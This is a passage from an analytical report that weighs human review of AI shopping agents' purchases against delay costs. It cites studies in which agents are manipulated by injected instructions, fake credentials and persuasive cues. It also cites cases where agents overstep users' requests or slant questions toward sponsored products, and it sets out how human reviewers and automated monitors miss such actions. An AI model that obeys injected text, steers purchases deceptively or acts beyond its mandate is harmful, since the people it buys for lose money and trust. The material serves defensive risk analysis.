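The design of that step can affect how many purchases are completed. In a three-month experiment described in W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation, Stripe Experiment, and Next Steps*, Stripe compared fingerprint checks on Mac computers with one-time passcodes. Completed purchases were 8% higher with fingerprints, and authentication took less than a third of the time. In preliminary results from a second experiment, Stripe (2023) found that offering such methods raised the authentication success rate by about seven percentage points. A principal who approves agent purchases with a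 passcode could probably lower q just by changing the method.

A buyer who abandons an authentication may still complete the purchase. W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2022), the minutes of a meeting of the web's main standards body, reports that buyers abandoned 12% of Microsoft's web authentications in the EU and UK. Judging by the trend in PayPal payments, Microsoft lost only 2–4% of conversions (completed purchases), because some buyers tried again or paid another way. At the same meeting, the payment company Adyen, which was running a pilot with Airbnb, put the drop-off from 3DS challenges at 5–9%. Microsoft's 2–4% is a reasonable first guess for q when the principal is at hand to approve, but it straddles the 2.9% limit in the running example.

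Someone other than the buyer can end a purchase. Batra and Blujdea report in *The truth about 3DS and conversion* that when Stripe requested 3DS for a set of US payments in 2024, conversion fell from 87% to 82%, although most buyers saw no extra step. Many card issuers had taken the request as a sign of fraud and declined the payment. Payments Dive gives the same explanation for the drop, but describes the two figures as approval rates for buyers who did and did not have to prove their identity. Tests of approval delays should therefore record whether the principal, the seller or the bank ended each purchase. Otherwise the estimate of q will include refusals unrelated to waiting.

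Larger studies without random assignment give conflicting estimates of how much authentication costs. Ardizzi (2017), in *Innovation in Customer Authentication Methods, Card-Based Internet Payments and User Experience*, used data from 58 Italian payment providers between 2011 and 2016. When the authenticated share of a provider's payments rose by one percentage point, online spending per credit card fell by about 0.3%. Weak evidence suggests that some of this spending moved to prepaid cards, so shops may not have lost all of it.

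More recent figures from Stripe look better. Japan made 3DS mandatory in April 2025, and *The conversion paradox*, by Batra and Blujdea, reports that conversion there averaged 93% afterwards, though 60% of the payments required nothing from the buyer. French card issuers challenge buyers about twice as often as issuers elsewhere in the European Economic Area, and conversion in France remains high. But Forter's *PSD2* (2026) says that one in six genuine European customers fails or abandons authentication. Stripe and Forter both sell products in this area, and Forter's figure, like Microsoft's 12%, probably includes people who completed their purchase some other way.

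*Need for Speed*, by Gallino, Karacaoglu and Moreno, used natural variation in the speed of retail websites and found that customers were most sensitive to slowdowns at checkout. Wharton Magazine's *Why Online Retailers Have a Need for Speed* reports that a 10% slowdown, about 0.3 seconds on a typical page, cut sales by 4.2%. An agent does not get impatient, so these findings are a reason to make approval screens load quickly, but they offer little evidence about requests that sit unopened for hours.

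### Reviewing without losing the deal

If the seller agrees to hold the price and reserve the goods, the offer cannot lapse while the reservation lasts. In the queue with 27 requests an hour, reviewing a $5,000 purchase would then gain about $12 instead of losing $18, so the principal could pay up to $12 for the reservation. But waits vary, and with a mean of 20 minutes, about 22% of requests would still be pending when a 30-minute reservation expired. Sellers of scarce goods also have little reason to offer a reservation, since they might have to turn away another buyer while the principal decides.

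Delayed settlement lets the agent commit to a purchase now and pay later. At the W3C meeting, a speaker for EMVCo, which maintains the 3DS standard, gave the example of a shopper who orders ten pieces of clothing, has a month to return some, and pays only for those they keep. This gives a reviewer plenty of time, and returned items need no refund. Delayed settlement does not work for things the principal uses at once, such as data or a taxi ride, or with sellers who insist on payment before delivery. The terms also have to include a right to refuse the goods, because a later payment date does not cancel the debt.

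With a cancellation window, the agent pays immediately and the principal can undo the purchase within a set time. The offer cannot lapse, but the reviewer has to act before the window closes. If the window is an hour and the mean wait is 20 minutes, 95% of reviews finish in time, which lowers the effective catch rate from 60% to 57%. If the mean wait is also an hour, the catch rate falls to 38%. More seriously, a dishonest seller can ignore the cancellation and keep the money, so the window protects against forged shops only if a wallet, card network or escrow service holds the payment until the window closes.

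Review after the fact causes no delay, but it mainly prevents further mistakes, so its value depends on how quickly mistakes accumulate before someone looks. The procurement agent described earlier placed forty inflated orders before its monthly review. At the same pace, it would have placed about eleven in the eight days that the AllPath operator typically took to remove a rule. That may be tolerable for frequent small purchases. For a single nonrefundable $5,000 booking, a review eight days later helps only if the principal can still dispute the charge.

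## Estimating the losses from manipulated agents

In the running example, manipulators succeed in 1% of purchases, and each success costs the principal 80% of the payment. Real losses vary widely. An agent can lose a whole payment to a fake shop, or a few dollars to a seller with a persuasive listing, and the small losses are much harder to count.

### Theft, steering and poor terms

In a theft, the principal pays and receives nothing, for instance because the shop was fake. The unrecovered share r can then be close to zero for a card payment and close to 100% for an irreversible transfer.

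Steering leads the agent to choose a worse or more expensive product than it otherwise would have. The goods still arrive, so r should include only the overpayment. If the agent pays $113 for headphones when an identical pair costs $100, r is 13/113, or 11.5%, assuming no refund. For a worse product at the same price, the overpayment is the difference in what the two products are worth to the principal.

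Poor terms result when the agent picks the right product but concedes too much in negotiation. Here r is again the overpayment, but the purchase counts toward p only if the seller deceived the agent, perhaps by inventing a rival buyer. If the seller just bargained better, the higher price instead reduces the margin m on good purchases. This can change the threshold substantially. If the agent in the running example regularly pays 2% too much, m falls from 10% to about 8%. Losing a good deal then costs less, so the break-even amount drops from $2,270 to about $1,200.

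The principal applies the break-even rule to all three losses by calculating p·d·r for each and adding the results. This calculation assumes that a reviewer who catches steering sends the agent back for the better product. With a 10% margin and a 5% overpayment, the steered purchase is still worth making, so refusing it would leave the principal worse off.

### Manipulation in a simulated market

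Microsoft has built a simulated market for studying these problems. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customers' agents looked for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor that offered everything the customer wanted at the lowest price. The agents searched, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

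They then let some businesses cheat by using fake credentials, persuasion (invented popularity or fear of competitors) and injected instructions, which are text that an agent may mistake for an order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually made fewer than one of three possible payments to the cheating business, although Gemini was more vulnerable to the stronger injected instructions in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injected instructions often redirected all their payments to the cheating business, and the two small models were also vulnerable to fake credentials and invented popularity.

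Every model strongly favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never taking the third. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model most resistant to cheating, accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. An agent can therefore be hard to deceive and still be bad at comparing offers. A business that merely answers quickly has deceived nobody, so its advantage reduces m and does not add to p, although a dishonest seller can answer quickly too.

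When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers. They also suggest that a different market design might avoid this.

### What a persuasive sentence is worth

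In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents a simpler task. Each agent looked at two product pages and put one product in its basket. The researchers added a line of text under one product's name, such as a claim that it was a best seller, and measured how much more often the agent chose it. They used ten such lines and 50 pairs of products, and ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

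The added line made Claude Sonnet 4 choose a product 37 percentage points more often. The increase was 31 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 for GPT-5. Thirty people given the same choices shifted by about 10 points. When the two products had the same rating and price, the effect rose to 53 points for GPT-5 and 62 for GPT-4o.

These shifts are not losses, though. The largest ones came when the agent had little other information to choose by, which is also when a wrong choice probably costs least. Some of the lines also gave a sensible reason to buy, such as free shipping. A principal can also reduce the effect easily. In a smaller test with six models, telling the agent that its user distrusted expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect.

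To estimate r, a principal needs to know the effect of manipulation in money. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured this by raising the price of the promoted product until the agent chose it only half the time over an otherwise identical one. The main subject was GPT-4o, an older model, which would pay 12.9% more for headphones described as a best-selling model chosen by over 10,000 customers and 19.8% more if audio experts recommended them. A warning that only a few were left added only 1.6%, even though GPT-4o chose those headphones 95% of the time at equal prices. Six sentences won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the extra amount GPT-4o would pay ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, so a test that counted only choices would rate them as about equally harmful.

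The results also depended on the model. For Claude Sonnet, the best-seller claim was worth 1.8% and the expert recommendation 1.6%. Buecheler and colleagues warn that these figures reflect both a sentence's persuasive effect and the model's sensitivity to price, and that the exact percentages change by several points when the task is worded differently.

Newer models can still be steered. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested which software tool an agent would pick for a job. With GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, praise that made no checkable claim raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. Both are small models, and larger ones may do better. A warning in the agent's instructions helped only one of five models. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) pitted an unknown brand against a famous one with identical specifications. Claims that resembled evidence, such as clinical trials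 or user testimonials, won the unknown brand 50% to 73% of choices, while open sales pressure won it only 10% to 13%. Steering therefore seems to work best when it looks like the information a careful buyer would want.

### What a weak negotiator costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, buying agents bargained with selling agents over electronics, cars and houses. When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, buyers using GPT-3.5 or small Qwen models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than a buyer using DeepSeek-R1. Weak sellers lost more, earning 7% to 14% less against a strong buyer.

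The buyer's budget also affected the price. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it, and on average they got discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than agents with tight budgets did. Some of the weaker models paid more than the list price after revealing what they could spend. A principal might therefore give the agent a modest target price and set the true limit only in the software that checks payments.

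In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees in December 2025. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions, Anthropic gave some employees Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20, so the difference was about 13% for sellers, within the range that Zhu and colleagues found, and about 12% for buyers, far more than the 2% they found. The gap for buyers may be larger here because used goods have no list price to limit what a buyer with a weaker agent pays.

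The employees did not notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

A newer model may not bargain harder for its principal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed to deals that gave the seller more of the gain.

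### Why dispute records miss steering

A bank handling a dispute can check whether the principal authorized the payment and whether the goods arrived and matched the description. A steered purchase usually passes these checks. The principal also has little reason to complain, because they never saw the better product the agent passed over.

A full record of the conversation may not reveal the manipulation. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), an assistant running on gpt-6-sol asked a simulated customer one question, and a separate recommender then chose between two products. When the assistant was told to slant the question toward a sponsored product, the recommender chose that product in 70% of cases instead of 40%. The customer was worse off in 12 of 40 cases and better off in none. A milder instruction, which mentioned only that the platform would benefit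 from the sponsored product, had no effect.

Li then had another model judge 20 of the slanted conversations. It rated the recommendation consistent with the customer's answer in all 20, including five in which the customer had received a clearly worse product. The recommendations did follow from the answers, but a customer who would have been happy with the sponsored product could have given the same answer to the same question. The judge also flagged in all 20 that the question had left out an important trade-off, so it helps to record what an agent asked and compared as well as what it bought.

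Dispute records can therefore give a rough estimate of p and r for theft that principals notice, but their estimate of steering will be close to zero regardless of its true level. A better way to measure steering is to rerun a sample of past purchases with the sellers' promotional claims removed and the products in random order. If the agent now picks something cheaper and just as good, the price difference estimates the overpayment. Even a household could do this, since it requires no new purchases.

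### Converting attack success into p

Researchers have measured injected instructions more carefully than any other manipulation of recent models. Anthropic commissioned a security evaluation from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In July 2026, the firm tested the latest versions of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model and setting. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data.

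The last two columns of the table below assume that 5% of purchases expose the agent to an attack and otherwise use the figures from the running example.

| Model and safeguard | Success rate per attempt | p at 5% exposure | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, automated check on actions | 0 of 720 | 0% | none |
| Latest Claude models, no added safeguards | 0.09% on average | under 0.01% | none |
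| GPT-5.6 Sol, automated check on actions | 5.83% | 0.29% | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% | 0.95% | about $3,100 |

The success rate per attempt is not p, because most purchases probably never meet an attack. The principal has to multiply it by the exposure rate, the share of purchases in which the agent meets one. If 5% of purchases are exposed and 6% of attacks succeed, then

p = 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3%

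The running example's original p of 1% corresponds to 5% exposure and a 20% success rate, which is close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. With a 6% success rate, exposure would have to reach nearly 14% for p to pass 0.82%, the level below which human review is never worth its cost in the example. An automated check that cuts the success rate from 19% to 6% can therefore remove the case for human review.

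If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence. If every repeat of a scenario gives the same outcome, the attempts amount to only 72 tests, and the rate could be as high as 4%.

The results also may not apply well to shopping. Trajectory Labs tested coding agents through its own browser connection, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser products. It had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who prepared for one of the tested models might succeed more often. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, although it did not see the scenarios beforehand. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated its automated check.

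Exposure is even harder to estimate. It rises with the number of pages an agent reads. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack and the agent read 50 pages per purchase, about 5% of purchases would be exposed. The risk extends beyond dishonest sellers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that both a website's owners and its contributors can plant instructions. A secure payment system does not reduce exposure. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that signed mandates protect a transaction's data after signing, but not the choice the agent made before it.

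The same multiplication works for steering and deceptive bargaining. The exposure rates in the next table are guesses. The 50% success rate for steering is based on GPT-4o, which still chose the best-seller half the time at a 12.9% premium. The bargaining row assumes that a successful deception costs about 2% of the payment.

| Loss | Exposure | Success rate | p | r | Average loss per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
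| Theft | 5% | 6% | 0.3% | 80% | $2.40 |
| Steering | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 11.4% | $2.86 |
| Deceptive bargaining | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 2% | $0.50 |

Steering costs more than theft in this illustration, although each steered purchase loses only about a seventh as much. If a reviewer caught 60% of all three, review would prevent $3.46 of losses per $1,000 but destroy about $3.80 of gains on good deals, so it would lose money at any amount. The 60% figure is surely optimistic for steering, since catching it requires knowing about a product that is not on the approval screen.

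### Losses reported in 2026

Very little data exists on real losses. There appears to be no public count of the purchases agents made in 2026, let alone of how many were manipulated.

The clearest reported loss was a cryptocurrency transfer, not a purchase. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that in May an attacker tricked two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into sending tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, about 80% of the money was later returned and the rest remained in dispute. That puts r at 20% at most, a quarter of the value in the running example. But one widely publicized theft is a poor guide to how much an ordinary shopper would recover, and it can't be used to estimate p.

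Fake shops may be a more common danger. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warned just before Black Friday that scammers were using AI to copy real stores and that shopping agents often could not tell the difference. Estimating the losses would require knowing how frequently agents encounter fake stores and what percentage of those stores they fail to recognize.

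Google searched an archive of billions of public web pages for injected instructions. Many of its early detections were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote such instructions as examples. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that the real cases were mostly experiments or pranks by individual website authors. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. To turn that increase into an exposure rate, a principal would need to know what share of pages contained an attack and how often shopping agents visited them.

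Insurers face the same gap. In April 2026, Fortune described a proposed system for reimbursing people when an agent fails, and its designers acknowledged that the main obstacle would be building accurate models to price the risk. For now, a principal should try a range of values for p, perhaps from 0.1% to 3%, and check whether the decision changes.

### When one manipulation works on every copy

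Copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes, so a manipulation that works on one copy will probably work on most of the others, whereas a trick that deceives one human buyer may fail on the next. Losses can therefore occur across many copies at the same time.

Suppose a firm runs 200 copies of a purchasing agent and each makes one $1,000 purchase a day. With p at 1% and r at 80%, the firm loses an average of $1,600 a day. If the manipulations are independent, about two purchases are manipulated each day. If they are perfectly correlated, no purchases are manipulated on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 200 are, and the firm loses $160,000. The average loss is the same, but the firm may not survive losing $160,000 in one day. If thousands of principals claim against the same fake shop or wallet provider at once, the money for refunds could also run out, and r would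 rise when losses are already at their largest.

Correlation also makes a clean record much weaker evidence that p is low. If p is 1%, the firm would almost certainly see at least one bad purchase within 30 days if manipulations were independent, but would have a 74% chance of seeing none if they were perfectly correlated. The number of separate attacks that the agents have faced therefore matters more for estimating p than the number of purchases they have made.

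Using agents built on different models should help, but only partly. The attacks that Trajectory Labs developed against Claude Opus 4.7 worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, in up to 19% of attempts, but failed almost completely against newer Claude models. Some weaknesses are shared more widely. Bansal and colleagues found a preference for the first offer in every model they tested.

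Once a provider learns of a successful manipulation, it can fix every copy of the agent and block the manipulation for all its users. A principal who reports a bad purchase quickly may therefore save other users far more money than the principal recovers.

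## How many bad purchases human reviewers catch

The reviewer in the running example stops 60% of manipulated purchases. The case for review is unusually sensitive to that figure. For the losses it prevents to exceed the gains it destroys, the break-even rule requires

d > (1 − p)·m·k / (p·r)

With the example's figures, the right side is 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.0396 / (0.01 × 0.80), or about 49%. A reviewer who catches a smaller share of bad purchases than that loses the principal money at any purchase size, even if the reviewer's time is free.

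| Catch rate | Break-even amount |
|---|---|
| 89% | about $625 |
| 60% | about $2,270 |
| 50% | about $25,000 |
| Below 49% | none |

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic has measured how often people catch dangerous commands, rather than bad purchases. Claude Code can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

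Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command they were shown. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that testers had approved and missed six that testers had refused. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click through them from the start.

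If people reviewing purchases also caught 13.6%, review in the running example would pay only when

p × 0.136 × 0.80 > (1 − p) × 0.10 × 0.0396

That requires a manipulation rate above about 3.5%, before counting the reviewer's time. At a catch rate of 5%, the manipulation rate would have to exceed 9%.

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a reviewer in the running example who refused every manipulated purchase and 2% of good ones would also approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they can push back when a request gives them something to think about. But they often reject a plan just because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad actions they catch.

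By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let almost any command run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without approval. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had grown less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry.

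This is usually called approval fatigue, but it may not mean that people stop supervising altogether. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

### From commands to purchases

Some of this should carry over to shopping, because a long run of harmless requests makes the next one look harmless too, whether it is a command or a purchase. But three differences suggest that people would catch a higher share of bad purchases. The testers had no money or code of their own at stake, judging a command takes technical knowledge while anyone can read a price, and few shoppers approve 50 purchases in one sitting. The main difference that would lower the catch rate is that the testers could see the danger in the prompt itself, whereas a basket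 from a forged shop looks ordinary.

People do much better when the problem is visible. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, almost the same as the catch rate in the running example. Still, 35% of them approved an unrequested $12 insurance policy, and 32% approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

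They also refused about 6% of the actions the task required, three times the example's wrong-rejection rate. With both of Yan's figures, review saves more than it costs only if p is above about 1.6%. So a 60% catch rate may be realistic for obvious overspending but still not be enough to make review worthwhile.

Hidden manipulation is much harder to catch. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people tasks to do with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, the attacker steered purchases by altering a travel agent's tools so that the agent inflated a competitor's price and pushed a preferred vendor. When the only protection was a general disclaimer at the start, 7.9% of participants later said they had noticed, or might have noticed, anything unusual. An alert that interrupted them raised this to 15%. In the earlier illustration, steering cost $2.86 per $1,000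 of purchases, so a reviewer who caught 15% of it would save 43 cents.

Technical expertise did not help. Across all nine tasks, 6.8% of technical professionals noticed something under the disclaimer, compared with 9.6% of other participants.

Reviewers miss steering partly because they look only at what the agent chose. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) compared people who used manipulative websites alone with people who supervised an agent on them. Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often on 10 of 16 designs, equally often on four and less often on two. They often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, which protected them even when they had not spotted the trick. But several never looked at the other products on the page, and only a third avoided the design that hid information.

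### When not checking is rational

Reviewers may catch few bad purchases because further checking isn't worth the effort to them, even if they aren't tired or careless. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much of a job to hand to an AI and how hard to check the result. More checking finds more errors, but with diminishing returns, and the worker weighs the benefit against the effort. The employer usually has more at stake in the result and bears less of the effort, so may want more checking than the worker chooses to do.

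For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work handed over. The worker therefore does best by handing over all of it or none, and a tiny change in circumstances can switch the best choice from one to the other. In Huang and colleagues' main example, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker, who therefore loses an average of 0.10 × 14, or 1.4 units, by handing the task over unchecked. A worker who is bad at checking will do the task personally if it takes 1.39 units of effort, but hand it over without any check if it takes 1.41. The difference between success and failure is worth 26 units to the employer, who then loses an average of 2.6 units from the handover and gains only about 0.4 from the saved effort.

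A small difference in checking ability can also lead a worker to hand the whole task to the AI. The worker may become just good enough at checking to do this before the checks are good enough to make up for the AI's extra errors.

In the basic model, once someone has handed over the work, the effort they put into checking falls gradually to zero as their ability to catch manipulated purchases falls. Adding a fixed cost for the interruption makes that effort drop suddenly to zero below a certain ability. Take a $500 purchase with p at 1% and r at 80%, so that a perfect check would save $4 on average. Suppose time costs 60 cents a minute, the interruption costs another 50 cents, and lost deals are ignored. A reviewer who can catch 24.4% of manipulated purchases in the first minute, and 24.4% of the remainder in each later minute, should check for about 2.2 minutes and will catch 46%. A reviewer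 who can catch 23.7% in the first minute should not check at all, even without any bias or fatigue.

Anthropic's testers may have made a similar choice, since they lost nothing by missing a danger. A principal who reviews their own purchases has more reason to look. The model is most worrying for an employee who approves purchases for a firm, because the employee bears only a small part of any loss. One remedy that Huang and colleagues analyze is to reward checking that the employer can observe. A better AI may not help, because it can lead weak checkers to hand over more.

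One illustration of how to fit the model uses data on one clinician and 38 patient cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases and took 173 seconds per case. With the AI's output, the clinician matched them in 15 cases and took 117 seconds per case. The AI alone matched them in 14. In the model, these results correspond to the clinician catching about 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference between working alone and working with the AI could easily be chance, so the example demonstrates the method but doesn't test it.

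### Whether reviewers lose the skill to review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A reviewer needs to know the task well and sense when something looks wrong. People keep those abilities by doing the task, but the agent now does it for them. The reviewer is then least prepared when the agent fails, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. If developers train agents on what users approve, the agents could also learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers accept.

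The studies Mitchell and colleagues cite link heavy use of automated systems to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance. For example, experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume an agent will follow its plan. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though that could reflect less effort at the time rather than a lasting loss of ability.

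None of this evidence is about purchases, but the argument seems plausible for steering in particular. Someone who has not compared headphones in two years may not know that $113 is too much for a $100 pair.

People may not adapt to overseeing agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while a person overseeing an agent has to follow and authorize a series of actions as they happen. There is some evidence that reviewers can improve, since paid raters got better with practice in a fact-checking experiment by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*. But those raters were researching the facts themselves, and reviewers who only click "approve" don't get that kind of practice.

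Breaks and rotation may help a tired reviewer, but a reviewer who no longer knows what things cost needs to do some of the buying. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both. They also recommend asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice.

### Fewer and better reviews

There is only weak evidence that fatigue explains most of the misses, or that asking reviewers less often would fix them. Yan also tested having a model approve eight of the 18 actions and send the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. People spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of eight, but blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than the 59.6% for people who saw everything. The whole study took about 11 minutes, so there was little fatigue to relieve.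 Anthropic's sessions were long enough for a decline, but its testers caught only 17% even early in a session, so eliminating fatigue would not have brought them close to 49%.

Giving reviewers better information has a larger effect. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, showed 80 volunteers an agent's requests on one of four approval screens. Half of the requests were bad. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but hidden instructions lead it to include raw invoice rows. The final request, to send a report to an approved auditor, looks harmless. The most detailed screen quotes the user's restriction and shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

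The last column below uses the running example's other figures and leaves out the reviewer's time.

| Approval screen | Bad requests stopped | Good requests refused | Median time | Review pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds | 2.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds | 2.5% |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds | 2.6% |
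| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds | 2.6% |

The fuller screens helped people stop many more bad requests, but people also refused more good ones, so review becomes worthwhile at nearly the same manipulation rate. Above that rate, the fuller screens make review more valuable. If p is 5%, reviewing a $1,000 purchase is worth about $15 with the fullest screen and $8 with the short description, less a few cents for the reviewer's time. The volunteers probably expected bad requests because half of the requests were bad. In real use, bad requests are rare, so reviewers would likely catch a smaller share of them and refuse a smaller share of good ones. Only 20 people used each screen, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

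A clearer display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the last, a new interface helped twelve participants find a web agent's errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than before. In an earlier study, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a food order, although the cart held two. An approval screen should therefore show the merchant's basket, as AP2's does, rather than the agent's account of it.

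Warnings seem to work best when reviewers can easily check them. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the interrupting alert raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, where checking was easy, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task. Showing another seller's price next to the chosen one would probably help reviewers catch more steering than a general warning to be careful.

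### An automated check as first reviewer

The check that outperformed Anthropic's testers is built on a language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has read, so neither can influence its decision. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking and flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reviews only the flagged actions and cuts false alarms to 0.4%. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in OpenAI's Codex, where a separate agent approves or denies actions in the user's place.

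The check still missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent overstepped, usually because it treated a loosely related instruction as consent. Anthropic says switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

People could recheck the purchases that such a check passes, or decide on the ones it flags. Rechecking what it passes seems nearly useless. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5%. The next table compares having people decide on flagged purchases with the alternatives, for 10,000 purchases of $1,000 each. It treats the check as free and instant, and combines the 89% catch rate with the 0.4% false-alarm rate, although they come from different tests of coding agents. For the human reviewer, it uses the running example's figures, including the 60% catch rate.

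| Arrangement | Net value if p = 1% | Net value if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every purchase | −$11,200 | −$54,800 |
| The check blocks whatever it flags | $67,200 | $3,100 |
| The check flags and a person decides | $42,300 | $4,000 |

Human review is most useful when the automated check is often wrong. When 1% of all purchases are manipulated, about 69% of flagged purchases are manipulated. A reviewer who can release flagged purchases then does more harm than good unless they catch at least 95% of the manipulated ones. When 0.1% of all purchases are manipulated, most flagged purchases are false alarms, and a reviewer who catches only 47% of the manipulated ones still does better than automatic blocking.

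Jain and colleagues found the same in their fact-checking experiment, which used 1,918 AI-written sentences. Individuals judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and an AI judged 87.7% correctly. Having people decide the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, by majority vote, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when they also saw the search results and evidence the AI had gathered, but not its reasoning or verdict. Showing the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led people to rely too much on the AI. A principal deciding alone would probably gain less, since majority votes were more accurate than individual judgments.

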